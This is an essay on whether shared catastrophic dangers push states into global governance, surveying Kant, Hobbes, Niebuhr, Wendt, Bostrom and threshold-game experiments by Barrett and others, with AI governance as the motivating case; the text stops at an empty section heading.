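# Does catastrophe compel global governance? The argument, the historical record, and the case for building AI institutions before a crisis

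## What does it mean to say that catastrophe compels global governance?

Global governance means the rules and bodies through which states manage shared problems without a government above them. Artificial intelligence (AI) has little of it so far. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) describes the international response as fragmented and "overwhelmingly non-binding". People who want firmer governance disagree about when it could come. *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) calls for an international AI agency before a catastrophe. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, says rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis that makes inaction unacceptable. Pre-emptive governance means building institutions before the harm occurs, and crisis-driven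 governance means building them in response to a disaster.

The disagreement revives an old argument that a danger to everyone will push states into common institutions, and perhaps into a world government, a single authority above states that can make and enforce law. After the atomic bombings of 1945, Albert Einstein and Robert Hutchins, the president of the University of Chicago, called for creating a world state immediately. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) recounts that they believed nothing less could prevent a third world war.

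### Necessary, desirable, or on its way

To say that catastrophe "compels" global governance can mean three things. The necessity claim is that people cannot be safe from catastrophe without global institutions. The desirability claim is that such institutions would be good to have, after weighing the power they would hold and the drawbacks of creating them. The causal claim is that the danger of catastrophe will lead states to build them.

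Showing that global governance is necessary does not show that anything will cause it to happen. Around 1960, Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau, two American realists, who explained world politics by states' pursuit of power and survival, concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary. But the United States and the Soviet Union would never agree to one, and *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* reports that neither man had an answer to that problem. More than sixty years later, there is still no world state. Perhaps they were wrong about necessity, since there has been no nuclear war either, though luck could explain that as well as deterrence could. Either way, a reader who accepted all of their reasoning in 1960 would have had no grounds to expect a world state by 1970.

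Niebuhr also doubted that a world government would be desirable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), he feared that it would have to rule by authoritarian means if there were no cohesive world society beneath it. Immanuel Kant had similarly warned in the eighteenth century that a universal despotism would end in "the graveyard of freedom". The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* makes a modern version of this argument, that people can leave a bad state but could hardly leave a bad world state. By contrast, Koenig-Archibugi, in *The controversial case for a world government*, thinks that a single world government may be both more plausible and more desirable than its critics allow. These arguments don't directly show whether states will build one, because states have often built undesirable things and neglected desirable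 ones.

Few scholars defend the causal claim in its strongest form. The political scientist Alexander Wendt does, at least in print, arguing that a world state is inevitable. *New Thinking on an Old Dream* treats his thesis as a deliberate provocation and calls desirability "the real issue". That is a reasonable priority for a philosopher choosing an ideal, but anyone deciding whether to rely on a future crisis to produce the rules needs to know whether the causal claim is true.

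Writing about AI often obscures this gap by using the word "we". Chesterman counts more than 400 uses of it in the 600-page book he reviews, and objects that a reason why "we" need global governance does not explain why those who hold power, meaning states and increasingly technology companies, would create it. He expresses both views about timing in two texts from 2026. With Wendy Hall, he writes that the world should not wait for a catastrophe to build its institutions. In the review, he writes that major change in the institutions of global order "requires crisis". These views are consistent because the first is about what states should do and the second is about what they tend to do.

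### Why states do not simply act on the danger

A citizen who poisons a river faces courts and police, but there is no equivalent for a state that does the same. Sovereignty, as Thomas Hobbes defined it in 1651, is supreme legal and coercive authority over a population and its territory, and nobody holds that authority over the planet. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning the absence of a ruler rather than chaos. States do sign treaties, and the English school of theorists stresses that they form a society with norms and rules they can enforce, but any enforcement has to come from the states themselves.

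Hobbes did not think that states had to escape anarchy as individuals do, because a sovereign protects its subjects' livelihoods even when sovereigns are in disorder among themselves. Ordinary people are therefore spared the misery of living with no government at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies this as the earliest statement of the view that a world state is unnecessary. Anyone who believes that catastrophe compels global governance has to hold that some modern danger now makes anarchy among states comparably miserable for ordinary people.

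Anarchy makes shared dangers hard to deal with because of what political scientists call the collective action problem. All states would gain if all acted, but each does better by leaving the effort to others. Suppose ten states face a common danger. Any state can spend 3 units on reducing it, and each contribution brings 1 unit of benefit to every state, including the contributor. If all ten contribute, each receives 10 and spends 3, for a net gain of 7. If only nine contribute, the tenth receives 9 and spends nothing. Whatever the others do, a state is better off by 2 if it doesn't contribute. If all ten are purely self-interested, none contributes and none gains anything.

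The textbook remedy is an authority that organises the common effort and shares the burden fairly. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* gives this as the main reason people worried about global problems turn to world government. But setting up the authority also takes a common effort, and each state would like the others to give up their freedom of action first. The remedy therefore supports the necessity claim but does not strengthen the causal claim. The causal claim might still hold if the danger were so large that no state gained by holding back. If one missing contribution meant ruin for all ten states, the tenth would be foolish to keep its 3 units. Much of the dispute is about whether real dangers work this way and whether governments would recognise this in time.

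David Collingridge described a further difficulty with new technologies in 1980. While a technology is young, society can control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, interests and habits have grown up around the technology, a condition known as lock-in, and control has become "costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that AI makes the Collingridge dilemma worse, because developers keep deploying it in critical infrastructure, where people may notice the harm only after it is significant. It also points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. Genus and Stirling complain that his readers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with his ways around it, which include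 keeping alternative technologies available, so that society does not depend on a single one, and managing how deeply a technology becomes entrenched.

Collingridge attributed delay to ignorance, since early on nobody knows enough to act. Political resistance can also cause delay, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. In their account, experts had long understood the risks that led to the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 and the financial crisis of 2008, and what the disasters changed was the political resistance. More research may supply missing knowledge, but it will do little to change the mind of a government that already knows the risk and prefers the advantage it gets from taking it.

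### Weak outcomes and strong ones

The claim that catastrophe compels global governance can be trivially true or wildly ambitious, depending on what counts as governance. Modest forms include expert panels, and treaties that oblige states to notify one another of an accident. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which first met in July 2026, is a modest form because its job is to report. The most ambitious form is world government, which the legal scholar Richard Falk said requires at least compulsory third-party settlement of all disputes, complete disarmament of states, a global legislature with the means to enforce its laws, and some centralised leadership. International control lies between these extremes and places a dangerous technology under an international body that can inspect, license or own it.

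States have banned both chemical and biological weapons, so a count of treaties would score the two equally, but the treaties have had very different means of checking compliance. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), based on research from about 2019, reports that the body overseeing the chemical weapons treaty had about 500 staff and a yearly budget of around €70 million. It sent inspectors to check compliance. The biological weapons treaty had a support unit of three people and no system for verifying compliance; negotiations to add one had failed in the early 2000s. Across global catastrophic risks generally, Rhodes and Kemp found that international law covers nuclear weapons and climate change but usually without clear enforcement, and that the institutions have largely failed to solve the underlying collective action problem.

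Inspection with enforcement is a sensible dividing line between strong and weak institutions. An institution is strong if it can check what states are doing without taking their word for it, and if a state that breaks the rules can expect to be punished. Otherwise it is weak. Weak institutions can still be useful, and some grow into strong ones, but states give up very little by joining them, so their existence is little evidence of what danger can compel states to accept.

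The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows why we need to decide how much governance a crisis must produce before we count the cases that support the claim. This malicious program locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded a ransom. Wilkinson and colleagues list it in their summary among the failures that led to better governance, because national cyber authorities grew stronger afterwards and states clarified which targets are off limits. Later in the same paper they write that it "produced minimal international governance". Both statements are fair, because WannaCry supports the idea that crises produce governance if the threshold is low and is a counterexample if it is high.

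### Dangers that people foresee and dangers that have struck

The other distinction is between a disaster that has happened and one that has only been predicted. A disaster that has happened can act as a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that draws political attention a forecast seldom gets. Those who want early action on AI are asking governments to act without that attention. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends oversight that covers risks nobody has yet observed, and warns that the chance to set up effective rules may not last indefinitely. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that companies and governments need arrangements for responding together before the focusing events that usually prompt them, and that these arrangements must work while people are still deeply uncertain about how AI systems will fail.

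An existential risk, in the definition Rhodes and Kemp use, is one with plausible pathways to human extinction or to a drastic and permanent curtailment of societal progress. Nobody can build an institution after human extinction, so institutions to guard against an existential risk have to come from foresight or from a smaller disaster that people take as a warning of a larger one.

That also limits what we can learn from the historical record. Rhodes and Kemp set the threshold for a merely *global catastrophic* risk at the loss of 10 per cent of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. Wilkinson and colleagues report estimates of 19 to 36 million excess deaths from the COVID-19 pandemic, less than half of one per cent of the world's population. The Second World War killed more than fifty million people, roughly 2 per cent of those then alive. The evidence on how states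 behave after disasters therefore comes from disasters well below the size that the argument is about, and it cannot refute the claim that only a truly enormous shock would compel global governance.

Some cases involve both a disaster that has happened and one that is predicted. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already happened, but Einstein feared a future war between two states that both had the bomb. Anyone classifying the nuclear case has to specify whether they mean the bombings or the predicted war.

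### A test for the causal claim

We can classify the cases by whether the disaster had struck or people had only predicted it, and by whether states built a strong institution in response.

| | States built a strong institution | States built a weak institution or none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The disaster struck** | Fits the view that catastrophe compels global governance | Counts against that view |
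| **People only predicted the disaster** | Counts against the view that strong rules come only after a crisis | Shows that the warning was not enough |

Arguments from history usually draw only on cases in the top left box. Chesterman supports his remark about crisis with the League of Nations after the First World War, the United Nations after the Second, the International Atomic Energy Agency after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the taboo on chemical weapons after their use in the trenches. Even if every example belonged in that box, the list could not show that disasters tend to produce strong institutions, because it is made by starting with institutions and looking for an earlier disaster. Disasters are common enough that such a search will usually find one.

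Suppose a historian lists ten strong institutions, each of which followed a different disaster. If 200 disasters of similar size occurred in the same period, only 5 per cent of them led to a strong institution. Suppose also that experts predicted 100 other disasters that had not struck, and that states built strong institutions against five of them. That is also 5 per cent, so in this invented example states were no more likely to build a strong institution after a disaster than after a prediction of one. The historian's list would not reveal this because, like the usual argument, it does not count the disasters that led to nothing or the predictions on which states acted.

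The items on the list need checking too. No inspectors enforce a taboo, and the United Nations generally cannot override sovereign states on technology, as Wilkinson and colleagues observe, so it belongs in the right-hand column on that subject at least. Chesterman also gives cases that complicate his rule. He cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, as proof that states can sometimes move swiftly. It may belong in the bottom left box if we treat the worst of the harm as a forecast when they signed. His example of failure is climate change, on which states have done little despite a fairly clear scientific consensus.

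Wilkinson and colleagues are more careful than most who argue from past crises. They say that not every crisis changes governance and that their chapter is no "comprehensive crisis audit", and they include COVID-19, which governments met with a patchwork of national measures. But all three of their detailed cases (the financial crisis, WannaCry and the pandemic) are disasters that struck. These cases suit their purpose of learning how to prepare for the aftermath of an AI crisis, but they leave the bottom row of the table empty, so nobody can tell how much the disaster added to what a warning alone would have achieved. Their statement that crises "frequently produce governance of some kind" may well be true, but "frequently" is a claim about a rate, and almost any response would count as governance "of some kind".

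## Why would a shared danger force states to unite?

In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Immanuel Kant argued that insecurity pushes states to unite much as it once pushed people to form governments. People want to live in society but also want everything to go their own way. Before they had governments, this made life so insecure that they reluctantly submitted to common laws. In his account, states then treat one another as those people once did. They fight and pile up arms, and suffer deprivation as a result even in peacetime. These burdens first push them into "inadequate and tentative attempts" at union. Finally, after "devastations, revolutions, and even complete exhaustion", they enter a league of nations in which a united power, acting under common laws, protects even the smallest state.

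Kant added that states could have learned to do this through reason at the beginning, "with far less sad experience". They could therefore have set up governance pre-emptively, but he expected them to learn by suffering. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) he settled for a weaker league, "a federation of free states", as the foundation for the law of nations. *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* (2022) points out that this federation would have no coercive power over its members. It would therefore count as a weak institution, whereas the league of 1784 would count as a strong one because it could enforce its decisions.

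### The argument in premises

Most later versions share a structure with Kant's:

1. People need political authority above all to protect their lives.
2. There is now a danger from which separate states, with no authority above them, cannot protect their people.
3. Only a common authority, or institutions that bind states almost as tightly, could give that protection.
4. So states need such an authority (the necessity claim).
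5. States will sooner or later build what they need in order to survive.
6. So states will build it (the causal claim).

Premise 5 moves from "states need it" to "states will build it", and nothing in the argument's first four lines supports that step. Anyone who relies on the premise has to name a mechanism that turns the need into action. The main candidates are fear, learning, conquest, selection and the struggle for recognition.

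### What might turn need into action

Thomas Hobbes argued that fear leads people to accept a government. Without one, they live in constant danger of violent death, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with allies. Everyone agrees that such a death is the greatest evil, so everyone has a reason to hand authority to a sovereign who can prevent it. Hobbes described kings in similar terms, "in the state and posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in neighboring states, but he never told them to set up a sovereign over themselves.

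*A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* extends Hobbes's reasoning in two ways. The first treats states as similar enough to persons for the same argument to apply. The second holds that states have no value of their own, so individuals should prefer a world government if it would protect them better. The paper also cites Hedley Bull, of the English school, who found nothing in Hobbes to suggest a contract among sovereigns, but also no good reason to resist a world government established by conquest. Both extensions concern what individuals have reason to want. They don't show that fear will produce a world government, since a frightened state can also add to its weapons, as the sovereigns Hobbes compares to gladiators do.

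Nuclear weapons made premise 2 much more plausible. In "Rise and Demise of the Territorial State" (1957), the political scientist John Herz argued that states owed their position to a hard shell of defensible borders, much as castles had owed theirs to their walls. Gunpowder had ended the castle's ability to protect people, and he expected air power and nuclear weapons, which can pass over any border, to do the same to the state. He thought people would eventually give their allegiance to whatever political unit could keep them safe. But this kind of selection requires a unit that offers better protection, and in 1957 no larger unit could stop a nuclear attack either. Herz revised his forecast in 1968, after states had persisted and new ones had multiplied.

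Around 1960, Hans Morgenthau called a world state logically necessary because he too had come to think that the state could no longer protect its people. He did not offer a mechanism that he expected to work soon. In *Politics Among Nations* (1948), he had argued that a world state would need a world community to support it, which diplomacy would have to build first.

James Burnham, an American political writer, thought conquest could unite states. He believed nuclear weapons would lead either to the destruction of civilisation or to a world empire that held all of them. In *The Struggle for the World*, Burnham (1947) argued that a true world government was impossible for the time being and that the alternatives were a communist conquest or an order led by the United States. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and it lost that monopoly in 1949 without having founded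 such an empire.

Daniel Deudney, a more recent realist, agrees that nuclear weapons have made anarchy among states intolerable but does not want to put the weapons under a single government. According to *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025), he proposes that states demobilise their nuclear forces, separate the parts, slow down their use and require several independent authorities to agree before anyone could fire. States would survive, but even the strongest would depend on this arrangement for its security. The mechanism is best described as learning, because states have to discover that mutual restraint protects them better than further arms. States would give up less than they would by surrendering to a world government, though each would still need a way to verify that the others' restraints were real.

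Alexander Wendt's *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) adds a motive besides safety: the struggle of individuals and groups for recognition, which means acceptance by others as having a legitimate standing of their own. Unequal recognition does not last, because the subordinate side resists and the dominant side gains little from the respect of people it looks down on. The logic of anarchy, including the growing destructiveness of war, then channels this struggle towards a world state. As Jebari and Adler describe the process, states first recognise one another, which limits what they fight over, and then cooperate against the few that still threaten the peace. But a state can always opt out of such a system, so recognition is only secure once a world state holds a monopoly on legitimate force and can stop anyone from leaving. Wendt guesses that this will take about 200 years.

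Wendt argues that only a world state would be stable, because every other arrangement has a flaw that eventually brings it down. Even if he is right about the other arrangements, a world state might be unstable too, since groups also struggle for recognition inside states, and some secede. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects to the word "inevitable", arguing that very little except death is beyond the power of human will and that Wendt both neglects human agency and relies on it. Wendt does allow that human choices matter along every path and can block progress for long periods. This makes his thesis more believable, but it also makes it hard to say what would count as evidence against it.

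Kant had considered whether selection alone could unite states. States might collide like particles, forming unions that the next collision breaks, until one happened to hold together. Kant thought this an accident that "could hardly occur", and assumed instead that nature was pursuing a purpose through war. Without that assumption, the process needs a great many collisions and humanity has to survive all of them, which is a severe restriction when the danger is existential. Jebari and Adler cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century, and calculate that at a constant rate the risk would reach 84 per cent over 1,000 years. The same rate gives about 31 per cent over Wendt's 200 years.

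### Do theories of international relations agree?

Jebari and Adler argue that, if humanity avoids extinction, it will probably unite under a "world system of governance". They define this by its effects: less war between states, an authority that states accept as legitimate for settling disputes, and much easier cooperation. A world state would qualify, but so would a union of sovereign states as close as the European Union. They argue that realism, constructivism (which explains states' behaviour through shared ideas such as honour and recognition) and liberalism (which stresses trade, institutions and democracy) each predict such a system. They are interested in whether the present is a "time of perils", a few centuries of high extinction risk followed by lasting safety. A world system of governance would explain the later safety, which other writers have mostly left vague.

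They draw on Burnham and Deudney for realism and on Wendt for constructivism. The liberal prediction combines three processes. Trade gives states more to lose from war. International institutions are hard to set up but easy to maintain, so states keep them and add to them. Democracies seldom fight one another, so the spread of democracy should bring disarmament and trust. If the liberals are right, these processes would lead to global governance without a catastrophe or even the fear of one.

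The three schools also agree less than the paper suggests. Jebari and Adler selected members of each school who foresee global governance, and they conclude only that "several proponents" do. John Mearsheimer, whom they call a leading realist, foresees the opposite. He argues that institutions mostly reflect the interests of powerful states, so other states will not peacefully submit to them, and that oceans prevent any one state from conquering the world. Jebari and Adler answer the point about oceans at some length, citing nuclear-powered fleets, long-range drones and cyber warfare. They say only that liberals dispute his view of institutions, although that is the objection that bears on whether states would build an authority by agreement.

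Their evidence on timing is also thin. World trade rose from about 25 per cent of global output in 1972 to about 63 per cent in 2022, and treaties and courts multiplied over the same period. They infer from this that a world system would take centuries rather than millennia, if it comes at all. But states can trade heavily while keeping their armies, and the inference assumes that the liberal account is correct.

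### A vulnerable world

Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) argues for premises 2 and 3 without relying on any existing weapon. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade.

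Three features define the semi-anarchic default condition:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It cannot reliably solve serious collective action problems among states.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

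Different black balls would call for different capacities that the world now lacks. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials, the world would need preventive policing. It would need global governance if a state could win a war by striking first, or if millions of actors each profited from adding slightly to a global harm.

Bostrom does not claim to know that the urn contains a black ball. The part of his hypothesis after "unless" states a condition, but he doesn't give a mechanism for meeting it or predict that civilisation will. Someone could therefore accept the whole hypothesis and still expect devastation. He offers one of the most general cases for line 4 of the numbered argument and leaves line 5 open.

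### Are states as vulnerable as persons?

Hobbes exempted states from the remedy he prescribed for persons because, he argued, kings still uphold "the industry of their subjects". The political theorist Charles Beitz gives further reasons to doubt the comparison between states and persons. States are less equal in power, and the weakest cannot suddenly destroy the strongest. States also have allies and some means of enforcing agreements, while persons in Hobbes's state of nature, as Beitz reads him, have neither.

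*A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* replies that nuclear weapons have made whole states vulnerable to sudden destruction. This answers Hobbes well, because a king cannot uphold the industry of a destroyed city. A second reply is that Hobbes exaggerated the misery of life without government for rhetorical effect. Elsewhere he allows that people in that condition have families, form alliances and make some binding agreements, so they are more like states than Beitz supposes.

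The second reply makes the comparison between persons and states closer, but it also weakens the reason for either to unite. If life without government was less miserable than Hobbes's most famous lines suggest, people had less to fear from it, and so less reason to give up their freedom to escape it.

### Could states survive without uniting?

Deterrence offers states a way to survive nuclear weapons without uniting. If each side can destroy the other even after suffering an attack, neither gains by attacking. The realist Kenneth Waltz thought this made nuclear-armed states cautious enough for anarchy to be bearable. On his view, Herz was wrong that a state without a hard shell cannot protect its people, because it can do so by threatening retaliation.

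There has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, but this is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent every year, the world would still have had about a 46 per cent chance of avoiding one for that long. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance would have been about 93 per cent. The record fits the lower figure better, but it can't rule out the higher one, which would make a nuclear war in the next century more likely than not. Deterrence also requires an enemy who can be identified and who wants to live. It does nothing against a pandemic or against the few people in Bostrom's scenario who would destroy civilisation whatever happened to them. Still, governments that believe in deterrence, rightly or wrongly, have an alternative to giving up their sovereignty.

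Another alternative is cooperation among the few states that matter most. The Cato Institute essay argues that China, the United States, the European Union, India and Japan could greatly reduce greenhouse emissions even if smaller states contributed nothing. Free riding would be less of a problem in such a small group, because each member would know that the arrangement was likely to collapse without it. Threshold games and experiments examine whether groups do cooperate when one missing contribution means disaster.

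*The Tower of Babel Revisited* objects to premise 3 more broadly. It argues that people move from "global threat" to "global governance" largely because both phrases contain the word "global", and that the threats differ too much for a single remedy. Asteroids may be an example, since one capable state might deflect one on everybody's behalf. But Jebari and Adler cite Carl Sagan's argument that without trusted global institutions a deflection system would increase the risk of extinction. A state that can steer an asteroid away from the Earth might also be able to steer one towards it. How much governance we need therefore depends partly on how far states trust whoever would deal with the danger, even in the case of asteroids.

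The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that unity would reduce extinction risk much, even if states did unite. The United States already looks after about 4 per cent of humanity, so a world government would have only about 20 times as much incentive to prevent extinction. Jebari and Adler answer that the main benefit would come from ending great-power rivalry. That seems right for wars and arms races, where the rivalry creates the danger. For a supervolcano, their argument depends on better cooperation instead.

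### Does fear create a community?

Reinhold Niebuhr attacked premise 5 in "The Illusion of World Government", published in 1949 as the post-war campaign for a world state was losing ground. He argued that nobody can create a government by decree and that a government can do only a little to integrate a community. He doubted that fear could make up for this, since he knew of many peoples whom fear of a common foe had bound together, but of none who had formed a community because they feared each other. Lovin, in *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal*, quotes a related essay in which Niebuhr held that all human communities had "a long history of organic cohesion" before anyone consciously tried to alter or extend it. In the same essay, Niebuhr observed that much of the enthusiasm for world government was "explicitly anti-Russian", so some of the apparent fear for humanity may have been fear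 of a rival.

During the war, the allies had a common enemy. The Spectator's *Factors of Cohesion* noted in 1943 that fear of an obvious danger partly held their partnership together, and warned that the peril of world anarchy was less vivid and would move nations more slowly. Many of the dangers people now cite in favour of global governance are more like world anarchy than a common enemy. Jebari and Adler, for instance, trace the risks from nuclear weapons, bioweapons and AI partly to arms races between great powers, in which each side's enemy is the other.

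Niebuhr also thought that the distribution of power mattered. In October 1945, in *The Atomic Issue*, which Providence magazine republished in 2020, he wrote that an international authority would find it easier to rule ten nations of fairly equal power than two. If one of the ten defies the authority, the other nine can support it, but if one of the two does, the only other nation is no stronger than the one defying it. This seems compatible with the Cato Institute's point that small groups find it easier to cooperate, because that point is about voluntary bargains and Niebuhr's is about a government over the parties.

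Deudney's reply to Niebuhr is that restraints on weapons need less of a community than a government does. Torbjörn Tännsjö, a Swedish philosopher who favours a democratic world government, would set up the government first and let it create the community. In *Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism* (2019), he admits that his earlier plan for gradual reform was naive and that no state wants to disarm before the others.

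Tännsjö's last resort is a coup in which members of the United Nations Security Council seize power to deal with global warming, backed by a worldwide popular movement and by governments that do not use their vetoes. The new rulers would lack legitimacy and would later offer democracy to gain it. He thinks much depends on how quickly the disaster arrives. If the damage builds up over 50 years or so, he expects rich countries to close their borders, which would make the collective action problem worse. A sudden shock, such as the collapse of glaciers in West Antarctica, might produce a global authority because nobody could mistake it for an ordinary conflict.

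The distinction between slow and sudden disasters is useful, but the coup is hard to believe. Tännsjö argues that nobody could defect afterwards because sovereign states would no longer exist. But he also says the new authority would at first have no forces of its own and would call on powerful member states to enforce its decisions. Those states would still control their armies, so they could refuse.

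### The danger of global tyranny

If states did create an effective world authority, it might itself become a catastrophe. Kant argued in 1784 that people abuse their freedom and need a master to restrain them, but that the master is also human and needs a master too. He concluded that a complete solution was impossible.

In the Cato Institute's essay, the worry is that a global tyranny could last longer than past ones because it would have no rivals. Rivals have brought down totalitarian states by force, as with Nazi Germany, or by setting an example of a freer life, as in the Soviet bloc. New technology might also help a world state watch its subjects, screen successors for loyalty and extend its rulers' lives. The essay gives the example of a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance each year of falling to dictatorship, and puts the chance over a century at 37 per cent. That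 is the chance that democracy survives; the chance of dictatorship is about 63 per cent. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, and the essay puts the probability of global totalitarianism in the next century or two at "far less than 50 percent".

Even a much lower probability would matter, because a tyranny that could never fall would itself be an existential risk. Jebari and Adler consider only extinction, so their estimate of the benefits of a world system of governance leaves out this risk. *The Tower of Babel Revisited* goes further and argues that a global sovereign with modern technology and a mission to save mankind would endanger humanity more than separate states do.

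Defenders of a world authority reply in different ways. Tännsjö calls it "obscene" to reject on principle something that might save humanity, and would confine the new government to global warming, though it is unclear who could hold a despot to that limit. Deudney's proposal is more reassuring because it never puts the weapons under one party's control. Koenig-Archibugi disputes that a world government would bring tyranny, but acknowledges that even committed cosmopolitans such as Jürgen Habermas and Martha Nussbaum stop short of a world state. The central question is whether an institution can be strong enough to stop a great power from causing a catastrophe and still be weak enough for others to stop it, which nobody has tested at a global scale.

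The risk of tyranny is usually an objection to the desirability claim, but it also weakens premise 5, because governments can foresee it. A greater danger gives states more reason to create a common authority, but that authority would also need greater powers, which gives each state more reason to fear whoever might control them. In 1945, power was divided between two camps that did not trust each other, and each could reasonably suspect that a world government would end up serving the other.

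## How do groups behave in models and experiments when disaster threatens them all?

A state has less reason to leave the work to others if failing to do its own share will bring disaster. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, by the economist Scott Barrett (2013), examines when this is enough to make countries cooperate. Barrett's model is about greenhouse emissions, but he thinks it could also apply to space debris, antibiotic resistance and overfishing. In each case there may be a threshold, the minimum common effort needed to prevent disaster. Barrett found that countries can often cooperate to stay safe if they know where the threshold is, but usually can't if they don't know.

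### A known threshold and an uncertain one

Suppose that ten states can each give up to 20 units of effort. A state loses 1 for each unit it gives and would lose 30 in a disaster. Everyone knows that preventing the disaster takes 150 units in total. If each state gives 15, it loses 15 and avoids losing 30. A state that gives less saves at most 15 but brings on the disaster, so it has no reason to hold back. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

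Giving nothing is also a Nash equilibrium. If the other nine states give nothing, the tenth can give at most 20 units, which is too little to prevent the disaster. The states therefore have a coordination problem rather than a collective action problem. Each is willing to give 15 if it expects the others to do the same. A treaty can create that expectation, and then, in Barrett's words, "nature herself enforces an agreement".

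Now suppose that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 100 to 200 units. Within that range, each extra unit lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 0.30 to the state that gives the unit and 3 to the group, but the unit costs the state 1. Below 100 units, an extra unit doesn't lower the chance at all. So no state gives anything, although all ten would be better off if each gave 20 and removed the danger. Even if the other nine each gave 20, the tenth could save 20 by giving nothing and face only a 20 per cent chance of disaster, an expected loss of 6. The average threshold is still 150, but uncertainty about it has turned the coordination problem back into a collective action problem.

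Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be does not have this effect. If the loss might be anything from 20 to 40, a state that cares only about the average loss will still give 15 to avoid it.

Knowing the threshold does not always lead countries to prevent a catastrophe. Barrett's full model includes a steady benefit that every country receives from each unit of effort, even if the total falls short of the threshold. In one of his examples, 20 countries would be better off as a group if they prevented any catastrophe that would cause each a loss of at least 50. But an individual country has reason to keep doing its share only if its loss would be at least 420.5. For losses between those two figures, the collective action problem remains.

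Barrett concludes that an approaching catastrophe with an uncertain threshold makes cooperation more important but no easier to achieve. If he is right, this kind of danger strengthens the claim that global governance is necessary, but not the claim that states will build it.

### What players did with a known threshold

Manfred Milinski and colleagues published an experiment on this kind of problem in 2008. As Barrett describes it, each of six players received €40 and chose in each of ten rounds whether to put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. They could not communicate. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left, and if it did not, each had a 90 per cent chance of losing that money. If all six gave €2 every round, each would keep €20, whereas if none of them gave anything, each would keep only €4 on average. Even so, only five of the ten groups reached the target.

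Barrett thinks most of these failures happened because the players couldn't talk, whereas countries can negotiate a treaty. Suppose all six players signed a treaty requiring €20 from each, and one of them then left. He calculates that the other five would do best to give €84 between them. The player who left could then pay the missing €36 or risk the disaster, and would expect to end up with €4 either way, instead of the €20 it would have kept by staying. This assumes that the five can commit to stopping at €84 and that the sixth will then pay. If it refuses, all six face the disaster.

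Experimental evidence supports the claim about communication. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a game by Tavoni and colleagues in which the software made three poor players give the maximum for three rounds while three rich players gave nothing. Left to themselves, groups tended to keep giving unequally. When players could make non-binding pledges, the rich signalled that they would make up for their late start, and groups were much more likely to avoid disaster.

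### What players did with an uncertain threshold

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested the model on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany. Ten groups of ten played each of the game's four versions. A player could buy up to ten chips for the group at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to every member. If the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding. The researchers did not tell the players that the game was about climate change.

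Eight of the ten groups avoided disaster when they knew the threshold was 150 chips. All ten did so when they knew the threshold but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, none of the ten groups avoided disaster, and neither did any of the ten groups that faced both kinds of uncertainty. Only four of those 20 groups bought enough chips to have any chance of avoiding it, and their chances ranged from 7 to 20 per cent.

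Players also kept their promises less often when the threshold was uncertain. When they knew the threshold, 98 per cent gave at least as much as they had pledged. When the threshold was uncertain but the loss was known, 82 per cent gave less than they had pledged. Players who knew the threshold proposed an average group target of 152 chips, and their groups bought 151 on average. Players facing the uncertain threshold proposed a higher target, 166, but their groups bought only 77. Many said afterwards that they had used their proposals to motivate others. An ambitious target is therefore weak evidence that a group will act, and Barrett and Dannenberg see the same gap between goals and pledges in climate negotiations.

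Two of the 20 groups that knew the threshold failed, each because a single player gave far less than promised. Only those two players, out of 200 in the 20 groups, did this. At that rate, a group of ten has about a 90 per cent chance of including no such player, but a group of 100 has only about a 37 per cent chance. A large group could protect itself by aiming above the threshold, but each member might then hope that the surplus would cover its own shortfall, which would restore some of the temptation to give less.

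### How much uncertainty is too much?

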